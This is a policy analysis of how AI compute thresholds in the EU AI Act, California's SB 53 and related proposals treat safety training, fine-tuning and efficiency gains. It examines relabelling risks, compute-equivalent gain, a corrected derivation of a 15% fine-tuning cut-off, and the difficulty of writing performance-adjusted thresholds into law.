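Much post-training improves safety and capability together. The training data for Thomson's first round of DPO included safety examples alongside mathematics, science, instruction-following and other material. Chen and colleagues report that scores for safety and values rose by 4.5% and reasoning by 5.1%, while coding fell by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%. The run meets neither of the exemption's conditions, even though part of it was clearly safety training.

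The developer could ask to exempt only the safety examples. Their compute is easy to estimate, because a dataset with 10% of the tokens uses roughly 10% of the operations, but their effects are much harder to separate from those of the other data. Chen and colleagues chose the proportions of all the datasets together, because the value of each one depended on the others. A dataset labelled "safety" might have improved reasoning, or other datasets might have prevented the safety examples from damaging it.

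InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run included pre-training text, which helped the model keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. If a developer adds such text to a refusal-training run, it is unclear whether the text is part of reducing risk or a separate effort to preserve capability. A rule that exempted only the refusal examples would encourage developers to leave out the text that keeps the model useful.

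Relabelling could remove much more compute from the count. Thomson's first round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for, among other things, making claims supported by its cited sources. In the smaller Thomson model, the share of such claims rose from 47% to 65%. A developer could describe this round as safety training, because almost a quarter of the safety suite's prompts test the reliability of information. Lawyers would also call the result an improvement in legal research. The round took about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP including the judges, roughly 350 times the total reported for the smaller Snowdon.

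Better safety scores alone would not justify the exemption. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making it more capable, then present the whole run as safety work. Casper and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for requiring evidence.

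Itemised reports would help most against relabelling on this scale. A regulator who saw a claim for 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP beside one for 1.2 × 10^20 would know which to examine first, and could ask for capability scores from before and after the run. The choice of tests would still matter, because Snowdon appears not to harm capability when tested on short questions but to reduce it when tested on long tasks. The regulator could require developers to name the tests before training, so that they could not pick favourable ones afterwards. Reports would also be more useful if they gave the total with and without the exempted compute, because the regulator could then reject a claim without recalculating the total.

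Reports work less well for mixed runs, because a developer can disclose every dataset accurately and still not know which one caused an improvement. Retraining the model without the safety examples would help identify the cause, but it would take roughly as much compute as the original run, which is a lot to use on supporting an accounting claim if the run is large. It would be simpler to count the whole run unless the developer can separate the safety work in advance.

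### How the EU's wording applies to refusal training

The AI Act does not expressly exempt safety updates, though a phrase in Recital 111 comes close. The recital says that the cumulative total includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Refusal training is meant to stop a model from doing something, so a provider could argue that it falls outside this description. But the recital lists fine-tuning as an example, and refusal training is usually a form of fine-tuning.

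The European Commission's guidelines are broader because they include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Refusal training changes the parameters, and the guidelines make no exception for its purpose, so the most natural reading is that its compute counts.

This is an interpretation, because neither text names refusal training. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could argue that the guidelines mention parameter updates only as an example of compute that contributes to capabilities, and that refusal training doesn't contribute to them. That argument is weaker for models without systemic risk, because the guidelines define training compute for those models by parameter updates alone and do not mention capabilities.

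On the same reading, the treatment of other safety work depends on how the developer uses it:

- Red-teaming does not count while it is purely diagnostic. If the developer trains the model on the resulting transcripts, the compute used to generate them probably counts as private synthetic data.
- Training a separate filter to screen users' requests probably does not count, since it leaves the main model's parameters unchanged.
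- Discarded trials in a search like Snowdon's are uncertain. The guidelines exclude experiments that help only through lessons learnt by humans, but in Snowdon's case a program proposed the trials and used their scores to choose the next ones.

A refusal-training run a year after release would probably add to the model's compute total. Although Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. It asks providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout that lifecycle.

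Safety training cannot remove a model from the systemic-risk class either, because the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for excluding a model with high-impact capabilities. The provider can still use the safeguards to help meet its duty to reduce the risks.

### Would counting deter updates?

Counting can change a model's classification only if the update is larger than the remaining room below the threshold. For a threshold T, current total C and update u, the share of the room used is

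u / (T − C)

A model with a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP has 10^24 left before it reaches the EU's threshold. An update the size of the large Snowdon would use 0.05% of that remainder, so the provider could make almost 2,000 of them. The Commission's 30% error margin on the existing total is more than 5,000 times the size of the update. Providers report the total to two significant figures when they notify the Commission, so one such update would normally not change the reported number.

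A larger safety programme could matter for a model close to the threshold. If safety training added 1.8% to the compute already used, as all of InstructGPT's post-training did, it could push a model over the threshold only if the previous total was above about 9.8 × 10^24. At 5%, the previous total would have to be above about 9.5 × 10^24. A model already over the threshold would keep its classification whether or not the update counted.

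The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts, so a provider that wants to stay below the threshold can usually reserve compute for safety training by making pre-training slightly smaller. Unexpected problems after release are harder to plan for, and a provider with very little room left under the threshold might delay a fix or choose a filter because training the filter would not count.

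A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission says it will consider how far the model's total compute exceeds the threshold. If the model crossed only because of refusal training, the provider would have a reasonable case. It would still have to meet the extra duties while the Commission considered that case, so some deterrent to refusal training would remain.

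For small updates, writing an auditable justification could take more effort than the exemption saves. A simpler rule would let providers exclude safety updates below a fixed share of the total, perhaps 0.1%, as long as they list them. Only larger exemptions would require a full justification. The limit would have to apply to all exempted updates together, or a provider could divide a large run into many small ones.

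Downstream modifiers have even less reason to avoid updates. One-third of the estimated compute for the original Qwen model is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, some 2,400 times the reported total for the large Snowdon. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites an argument by Hacker and Holweg that the one-third rule may miss methods that substantially change a model's behaviour with negligible compute. Snowdon supports this concern, since it changed the political neutrality score by 34 points and the safety score by 17 using about 0.014% of the original compute. A small fine-tuning run can also weaken a model's safeguards, so low compute does not mean minor consequences. A provider that excludes a safety update from its compute total should therefore still have to record the change and retest the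 model.

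## Expressing performance gains as equivalent compute

An operation count shows how much compute an update used but not how much it improved the model. Compute-equivalent gain measures the improvement by how many times more compute the original training run would have needed to match it. If a fine-tuned model performs as well as an untuned one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5, however little compute the fine-tuning used. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure because points on different tests are not comparable. Ten points in mathematics may represent more or less progress than ten points in general knowledge, but both gains can be expressed in terms of training compute.

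### Calculating the gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Test a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Test a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Find the compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step needs a curve that relates performance to training compute. Suppose the accounting company's model is the middle one of three that its developer trained in the same way, using 7.2 × 10^22, 7.2 × 10^23 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Before fine-tuning, they score 47%, 61% and 75% on the bookkeeping test. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 14 points, so a straight line fits the scores against the logarithm of compute:

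S(C) = 61 + 14 × log₁₀(C / (7.2 × 10^23))

Fine-tuning raised the middle model's score by seven points, to 68%. On this line, that rise corresponds to half an order of magnitude of training compute, so C′ / C is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Without fine-tuning, the developer would have needed about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same score. Fine-tuning used 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, 1/75,000 of the original training compute.

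For any straight-line fit of this kind,

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(ΔS / b)

where ΔS is the number of points gained and b the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Because ΔS is in the exponent, small errors in the score become large errors in the result. If test noise could have shifted the company's improvement by four points either way, the gain could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.1.

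The slope matters even more. If a tenfold increase in compute added only two points on bookkeeping, the same seven-point improvement would give a gain of about 3,200.

The formula still works when a score stays the same or falls. A safety update that leaves the score unchanged has a gain of 1, and one that lowers the bookkeeping test score by seven points has a gain of 0.32. Energy per point is undefined in the first case and misleading in the second.

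Davidson and colleagues point out that the gain could equally be defined as how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the original score. The two definitions agree only if the enhancement is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale. Suppose fine-tuning helps larger models more, so that fine-tuned models gain 18 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 14. The company's model still has a gain of 3.2 under the first definition, but only 2.4 under the second.

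### What the 2023 review found

Davidson and colleagues examined published results for fourteen enhancements, including fine-tuning, better prompts and programs that choose among many answers, but ran no new experiments. Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would, although fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

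Many of these figures are lower bounds, because few of the papers had enough data for a full curve. If a small model with an enhancement beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tests at more than 20 times. They found no significant improvement on translation, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

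When a paper reported scores for two model sizes without the enhancement, a line between those scores, plotted against compute on a log scale, gives an estimate of the equivalent compute gain. In one case, researchers trained a checker of mathematical solutions on human judgements of every step instead of on final answers alone, which raised accuracy by about 8 points. Without this change, a model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute of a smaller one had scored 20 points higher. The improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

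Estimated gains varied widely between tests. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM models on carefully cleaned scientific documents, which took about 10% as much compute as pre-training. On a hard mathematics test, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which implies a gain of more than 67-fold. On an easier mathematics test, the estimated gain was 5-fold. Fitting a straight line to the harder test's results gave an estimate of 1,700-fold, or 1.2 million-fold when the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line fit is wrong.

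InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 when people rated how well it followed instructions, which its developers had trained it to do. InstructGPT gained more than 130 on a few standard language tests, but it showed no gain on many others.

Several sources of error push the estimates upwards. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. Google trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, so comparisons with it understate what extra compute can achieve and overstate the value of the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues got smaller figures when they used a different set of models to re-estimate the gain from asking a model to reason step by step. They have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the whole set informative. Averaging the estimates would reduce random errors but would not remove a bias that most of them share.

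The measure also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. One enhancement with a gain above 26 had the model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model choose the best, which multiplied the compute needed to answer by about 200. That increase would matter to a company answering millions of questions, though perhaps not to a user with only a few.

### How the gain changes with scale

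A broader measure of performance can reduce dependence on a single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates capability and difficulty on the same scale.

They then compared capability with training compute in three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models across the field improved by about 0.297 a year beyond what their compute explained. Dividing the yearly improvement by the Llama slope and exponentiating gives exp(0.297 / 0.168), so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

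That estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mostly because the three generations have different slopes. An improvement of 0.3 on the scale is equivalent to 4.5 times the compute on the Llama 2 slope and 12 times on the Llama 3.1 slope. A regulator converting one model's improvement into compute would also have to choose a slope, and could not determine which to use from that model's results alone.

Estimates for post-training alone are less formal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency a further threefold each year. Ho and Berg estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite that estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and note that reasoning models use much more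 compute to answer.

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it for pre-training by training small versions of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and of the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a relatively weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. The ratio kept growing because the Transformer's performance improved faster with compute.

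The same improvements can therefore be worth very different amounts to small and large developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress from 2012 to 2023 amounts to a factor of about 3,360 at 2023 compute levels, but perhaps only 20 for a run of 10^16 FLOP. The first figure is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters. The growing ratio between the two designs is better supported because it appears within the range they tested.

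Compute-equivalent gain also depends on the baseline, so a developer could report rapid progress or none from the same models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models whose gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

A developer also cannot calculate the combined gain from separate improvements by multiplying their individual gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one at a time, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7-fold. Davidson and colleagues had expected similar diminishing returns for post-training but lacked the data to check.

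### The derivation of a 15% cut-off

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a scaling law to estimate how much fine-tuning makes a detectable difference. Their estimate is 15% of the original training compute, and they propose that fine-tuning above this level should count towards a compute threshold.

Their data come from the 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model whose developers studied how to divide compute between model size and training data. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%. They take a fall of two standard deviations, or 2%, as a real improvement with 95% confidence. They then assume that loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), which gives

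0.98^(−1 / 0.15) = 1.144

A 2% fall would therefore take 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

This formula assumes that more compute could eventually remove the whole loss. In the Chinchilla law, part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The exponent applies only to the rest:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−0.15)

Here E is the irreducible loss and k is a constant. Gundlach and colleagues, who give Chinchilla's exponent as 0.154, also subtract an irreducible loss before fitting their own curves.

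Pistillo and Villalobos do not make this correction, and it changes the answer considerably. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.69 and the total 1.94, illustrative values close to those usually quoted for Chinchilla. A 2% fall in the total is about 0.039, so the reducible part has to shrink from 0.25 to about 0.211. The compute has to grow by a factor of

(0.211 / 0.25)^(−1 / 0.15) ≈ 3.1

A 2% fall in loss therefore takes about three times the original compute, or an extra 210% instead of 14.4%. Adding 15% more compute would lower the loss by about 0.3%, well within the 1% standard deviation.

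The exact constants are uncertain, but the correction is substantial over a wide range of values. If 50% of the loss were irreducible, cutting the total loss by 2% would take 1.31 times the compute. If 80% were irreducible, it would take twice the compute, and at 90%, 4.4 times. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on different data, an irreducible loss of 1.69 and a total loss of 1.94 would give a factor of about six. The factor also grows as models improve, because 2% of the total loss becomes a larger share of the reducible loss.

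Replacing 15% with 210% would not solve the problem, because this law applies to pre-training. It describes how loss on general text changes when a developer increases model size and the amount of data together. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged and often uses data chosen for a particular task. A small fine-tuning run can greatly improve performance on that task without lowering the loss on general text.

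Pistillo and Villalobos present evidence of this themselves. They chart three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, that scored higher than their base models after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute. They also cite a method that greatly improved results on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of it. They reply that fine-tuning rarely creates new general capabilities, and that the cut-off should separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining. The pre-training law is most relevant to disguised retraining, where a developer continues training on general text, but the correction for irreducible loss then applies in full. A 15% cut-off may still be convenient, but this derivation does not show that it marks a detectable change in capability.

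### Post-training curves that level off

Researchers have also measured how performance grows with post-training. For supervised fine-tuning, the amount of data can matter more than the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned from human demonstrations to answer questions with a web browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one, which is about 13 times as large.

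The most detailed results for reinforcement learning come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share they solved from a held-out set. Their curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total improvement, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

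For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the curve, which had a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law like those used for pre-training, fitted to the same data, predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the original curve's stayed at 64.5%.

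*Predictable GRPO* (2026) also reports that a levelling curve fits reinforcement learning well, in this case the rewards during training for three models.

Many of the design choices that Khatri and colleagues tested mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one set-up, but made little difference to a model of the same size once they had adopted their other improvements. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final score. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the same distinction to interpret benchmark results, since a higher score alone does not show whether a method is faster or has a higher ceiling.

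A faster method can have a constant efficiency factor even if the curve levels off. If it halves C_mid and changes nothing else, the developer needs half as much compute to reach any given score. A method that raises the ceiling has no constant factor. Suppose an old and a new recipe both start at 20%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 1,000 GPU-hours, but the ceiling is 60% for the old recipe and 70% for the new one.

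| GPU-hours with the new recipe | Score | GPU-hours with the old recipe for the same score | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30% | 333 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 1,667 | 1.7 |
| 3,000 | 57.5% | 15,000 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 60% | No amount is enough | None |

A developer who tested both recipes for 250 GPU-hours might conclude that the new one was 30% more efficient. At 4,000 hours, however, the new recipe reaches a score that the old one can approach but never reach.

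The gain from doubling compute also varies within a single recipe. Under the old recipe, going from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours adds 6.7 points, while going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds 2.1.

A developer with only a short run cannot tell where performance will level off. In a theoretical analysis, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line against the logarithm of compute and a levelling curve both closely approximate reinforcement learning performance over a limited range. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a straight line in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because most of their runs ended long before performance levelled off.

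Shen and colleagues also studied how pre-training affects the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained chess-playing language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters and ran 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games in pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher afterward. They found the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text. The same amount of reinforcement learning compute can therefore produce different improvements in two models of the same size.

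The scoring method for the chess puzzles also mattered. Reinforcement learning substantially raised the success rate when a model had one attempt at each puzzle, but when one success in 16 attempts was enough, larger models barely improved and sometimes got slightly worse. The compute-equivalent gain for the same run could therefore be well above 1 on the first measure and at or below 1 on the second.

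### Comparison with energy per performance

Unlike energy per performance, compute-equivalent gain does not depend on how much energy the improvement took. Either metric can change without the other, as the table shows for changes to the accounting company's run.

| Change | Energy per point | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on a chip that uses half the energy | Halves | No change |
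| Twice the energy for the same final score | Doubles | No change |
| A test on which larger models improve less, with the same seven-point rise | No change | Rises |
| No improvement in the score | Undefined | 1 |

An engineer comparing runs by energy per point has to keep the test, the starting model and the machine the same. Compute-equivalent gain does not depend on the machine, but it requires a family of models trained in the same way, and few downstream modifiers will have one. The accounting company could calculate its energy per point from its own records, but it could calculate its compute-equivalent gain only because the developer had trained two other models for comparison.

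Neither energy per point nor compute-equivalent gain carries over reliably from one task to another. Minerva's compute-equivalent gain differed between the two mathematics tests, and its energy per point would have differed too. The two differences would not necessarily have been proportional, because compute-equivalent gain depends on how much scores on each test rise with model size as well as on the points gained.

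Model size can also change both measures. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model passed the final score of their 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Points per GPU-hour measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. The comparison leaves out pre-training, so the larger model may not have taken less compute overall.

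Software can also change energy per point on the same chip. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a way of organising a Transformer's calculations that saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so a method that reduced the time their chips spent waiting counted as an efficiency improvement. They would have measured a smaller improvement if they had counted operations instead.

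An energy reading cannot replace the scaling curve. To use the formula for compute-equivalent gain, the company needs to know how many points a tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds. Dividing its 12 kilowatt-hours by 1.7 kilowatt-hours per point only gives the seven points it already knew from the test.

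## Whether efficiency factors can be used in thresholds

Compute-equivalent gain is a multiple of training compute, so a legislator could multiply each model's operation count by its gain and compare the result with the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performed like one trained with 10^25 FLOP would count as 10^25 FLOP. The laws now in force count raw operations, sometimes with a separate limit for modifications. The attempts to adjust for performance come from a dropped draft bill, company policies and academic proposals.

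### Raw counts

The lower of the EU's two compute thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. It applies to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. The European Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is.

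The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which a model is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A provider that disputes this presumption for its model has to supply the evidence.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^25 therefore crosses the threshold. Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal rule that has since been revoked, also used 10^26, but Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

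Under a raw count, 10^22 operations of fine-tuning add 10^22 to the total whether they transform the model or achieve nothing.

### Separate limits for modifications

The EU's one-third rule for downstream modifiers is based on whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the one-third figure as indicative.

The limit is relative to the original training compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. With full fine-tuning, a third of the original compute is enough to train on about a third of the original number of tokens. LoRA takes fewer operations per token, so a modifier using it could train on about half the original number before reaching the limit.

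Some modifiers do not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. They use a fallback value instead:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original model poses systemic risk;
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it does not.

The fallback is usually stricter than the real limit. If the original model took 10^24 FLOP, the real limit is a third of that, 3.3 × 10^23, which is ten times the fallback value. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore subject its customers to duties they would otherwise avoid.

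The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes another developer's model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the modification used only 31% of the original compute, so the company would not normally become the provider. The same could happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still find the change significant, but only if it became aware of the model.

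California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of one would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That amount of compute is 30% of the original for a model just over the 10^26 threshold, which is close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

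A draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) would also set a fixed limit, restricting post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used six times that. Such a low limit would be difficult to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals including this one, argues that hidden facilities become much harder to find as they get smaller. It reports that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^23 operations in seven hours, while 100 of them, drawing about 100 kilowatts, would take a month.

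Five of the eight proposals include monitoring electricity consumption to find undeclared facilities. Inspectors can do this without converting the readings into operations. To enforce a limit on post-training, they would also need to know what the chips in each declared facility were doing. A lower limit, whether set directly or derived from an efficiency factor, would bring more facilities into the search.

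### Counts adjusted for performance

A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 came closest to writing performance into a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common general benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer with much better methods could therefore have been covered while using far less compute. The final bill dropped this wording.

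The draft's reference point was hard to use. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had crossed 10^26 by the end of 2024, so a developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to a level of performance that nobody had measured. The wording also tied that level to 2024 methods. As methods improved, models trained with less and less compute would have reached it, and the law would eventually have covered companies far from the frontier.

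AI companies have used effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, to schedule tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for new evaluations when effective compute had grown fourfold, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for them when it had doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase. A developer that used 1.5 times as much raw compute as before, and believed its methods were twice as efficient, would calculate that its effective compute had tripled. That increase would have triggered tests under OpenAI's rule but not under the other two.

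An efficiency factor is easier to use for this purpose than in a law. Each company compares its new model with its own previous one, using records and smaller experiments it already has. If it gets the factor wrong, it runs a test somewhat too early or too late. A legal threshold requires comparing different companies' models, and an error can impose duties on the wrong company.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original compute, a rule that needs no measure of performance. They are concerned that a developer with a model below the threshold might improve it by fine-tuning, to avoid the threshold it would cross by training a larger model from scratch.

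With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the 15% rule matters only for models already close to it. If fine-tuning adds 15%, the original model must have used at least 8.7 × 10^25 operations (10^26 / 1.15) for the total to reach the threshold. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would reach only about 1.7 × 10^25 with 15% added. To reach 10^26, its developer would have to add 8.5 × 10^25 operations, almost six times the original compute, which would count as retraining by any definition.

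The rule would also be weaker than California's current law. In the earlier example, 10^25 operations of fine-tuning raised a model's total compute from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. California counts that fine-tuning, but it is only 10.5% of the original compute, so it would not count under the 15% rule. If the rule applied to each run separately, a developer could carry out several runs of 14% without any of them counting.

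Pistillo and Villalobos do recommend efficiency adjustments for other techniques. They suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer uses an existing model to help train another, as in distillation. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, they put the saving at 20% to 76%. If the saving is 76%, the regulator would divide the reported compute by 0.24, because the developer used 24% of what it would otherwise have needed. An expanded model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore count as anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

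A regulator could avoid that range by publishing one standard factor for each technique. Developers would know the factor before training, without testing anything. But the same factor would apply to a distilled model that learned a great deal from its teacher and to one that learned very little. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that the available estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. When a developer combines several techniques, multiplying their factors would probably overstate the total savings, as Gundlach and colleagues found for changes to pre-training.

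### One model under each rule

Suppose a company fine-tunes another developer's model, which was trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning uses 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, 1% of the original compute. The table shows how the rules would treat the result. The efficiency factors of 5 and 20 are within the range of gains that Davidson and colleagues found.

| Rule | Figure compared with the limit | Result |
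|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| State laws, 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| EU one-third rule | 1% | The company does not become the provider |
| Draft treaty, 10^23 for post-training | 1.5 × 10^22 | Below |
| 15% rule | 1% | The fine-tuning does not count |
| 10^25 with an efficiency factor of 5 | 7.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| 10^25 with an efficiency factor of 20 | 3 × 10^25 | Above |
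| May 2024 draft of SB 1047, with a factor of 20 | 3 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |

The model would cross the EU's threshold at an efficiency factor of about 6.7. A one-point difference in a test score can move the estimate from one side of that figure to the other. On the bookkeeping test used earlier, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 14 points. A gain of 11 points gives a factor of 6.1 and an adjusted count of 9.2 × 10^24, while a gain of 12 points gives 7.2 and 1.08 × 10^25. If the test has 500 questions, whether the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities depends on a difference of five answers.

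The choice of test can matter even more. Minerva's gain was a factor of 5 on one of its two mathematics tests and more than 67 on the other. Under these factors, a model with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the first test and at least 10^26 FLOP on the second.

A law would also have to specify that the factor multiplies the original training compute. If a regulator applied the factor of 20 only to the fine-tuning compute, the adjusted total would be 1.8 × 10^24 instead of 3 × 10^25.

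The threshold would need adjusting too. Developers were already fine-tuning their leading models when the EU chose 10^25, so a model with that much raw compute normally had some post-training gain. If ordinary post-training counts as a factor of 5 and the regulator multiplies every model's compute by it, the threshold falls in practice to 2 × 10^24 raw FLOP. To avoid this, the regulator would have to measure each model's gain relative to the normal post-training of a reference year, or raise the threshold by the same factor.

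### Applying a factor to individual models

Providers need to know early whether a model will cross a threshold. Under the AI Act, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will, and the Commission expects them to estimate compute before the large pre-training run starts. At that stage a provider has reserved its chips and planned the run, but it may not have chosen the fine-tuning data. It could forecast the efficiency factor, and the Commission already accepts forecast benchmark results from providers who contest their classification. However, a small error in the forecast score becomes a large error in the factor.

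The factor can also change after release, when other companies fine-tune the model or users have it use more compute per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer typically lets a model match one trained with about 100 times as much compute. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but only for customers willing to pay for the extra compute. Its provider could not know the highest factor in advance. A factor used in law would need to assume a standard amount of compute per answer.

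Raw compute counts and efficiency factors are more evenly matched on verification. A raw count can be wrong without anyone noticing, because authorities rely on self-reported figures. A benchmark score is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. However, a regulator would also need a family of comparable models to turn the score into an efficiency factor. Erben and colleagues consider efficiency experiments at frontier scale prohibitively expensive, and ask whether enforcement authorities could fund targeted ones themselves.

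They also suggest using performance to check compute reports. The regulator would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The provider might have under-reported its compute or found a better method, and the regulator could not tell which from the score alone. A rough efficiency factor is good enough here because it would only prompt an inquiry.

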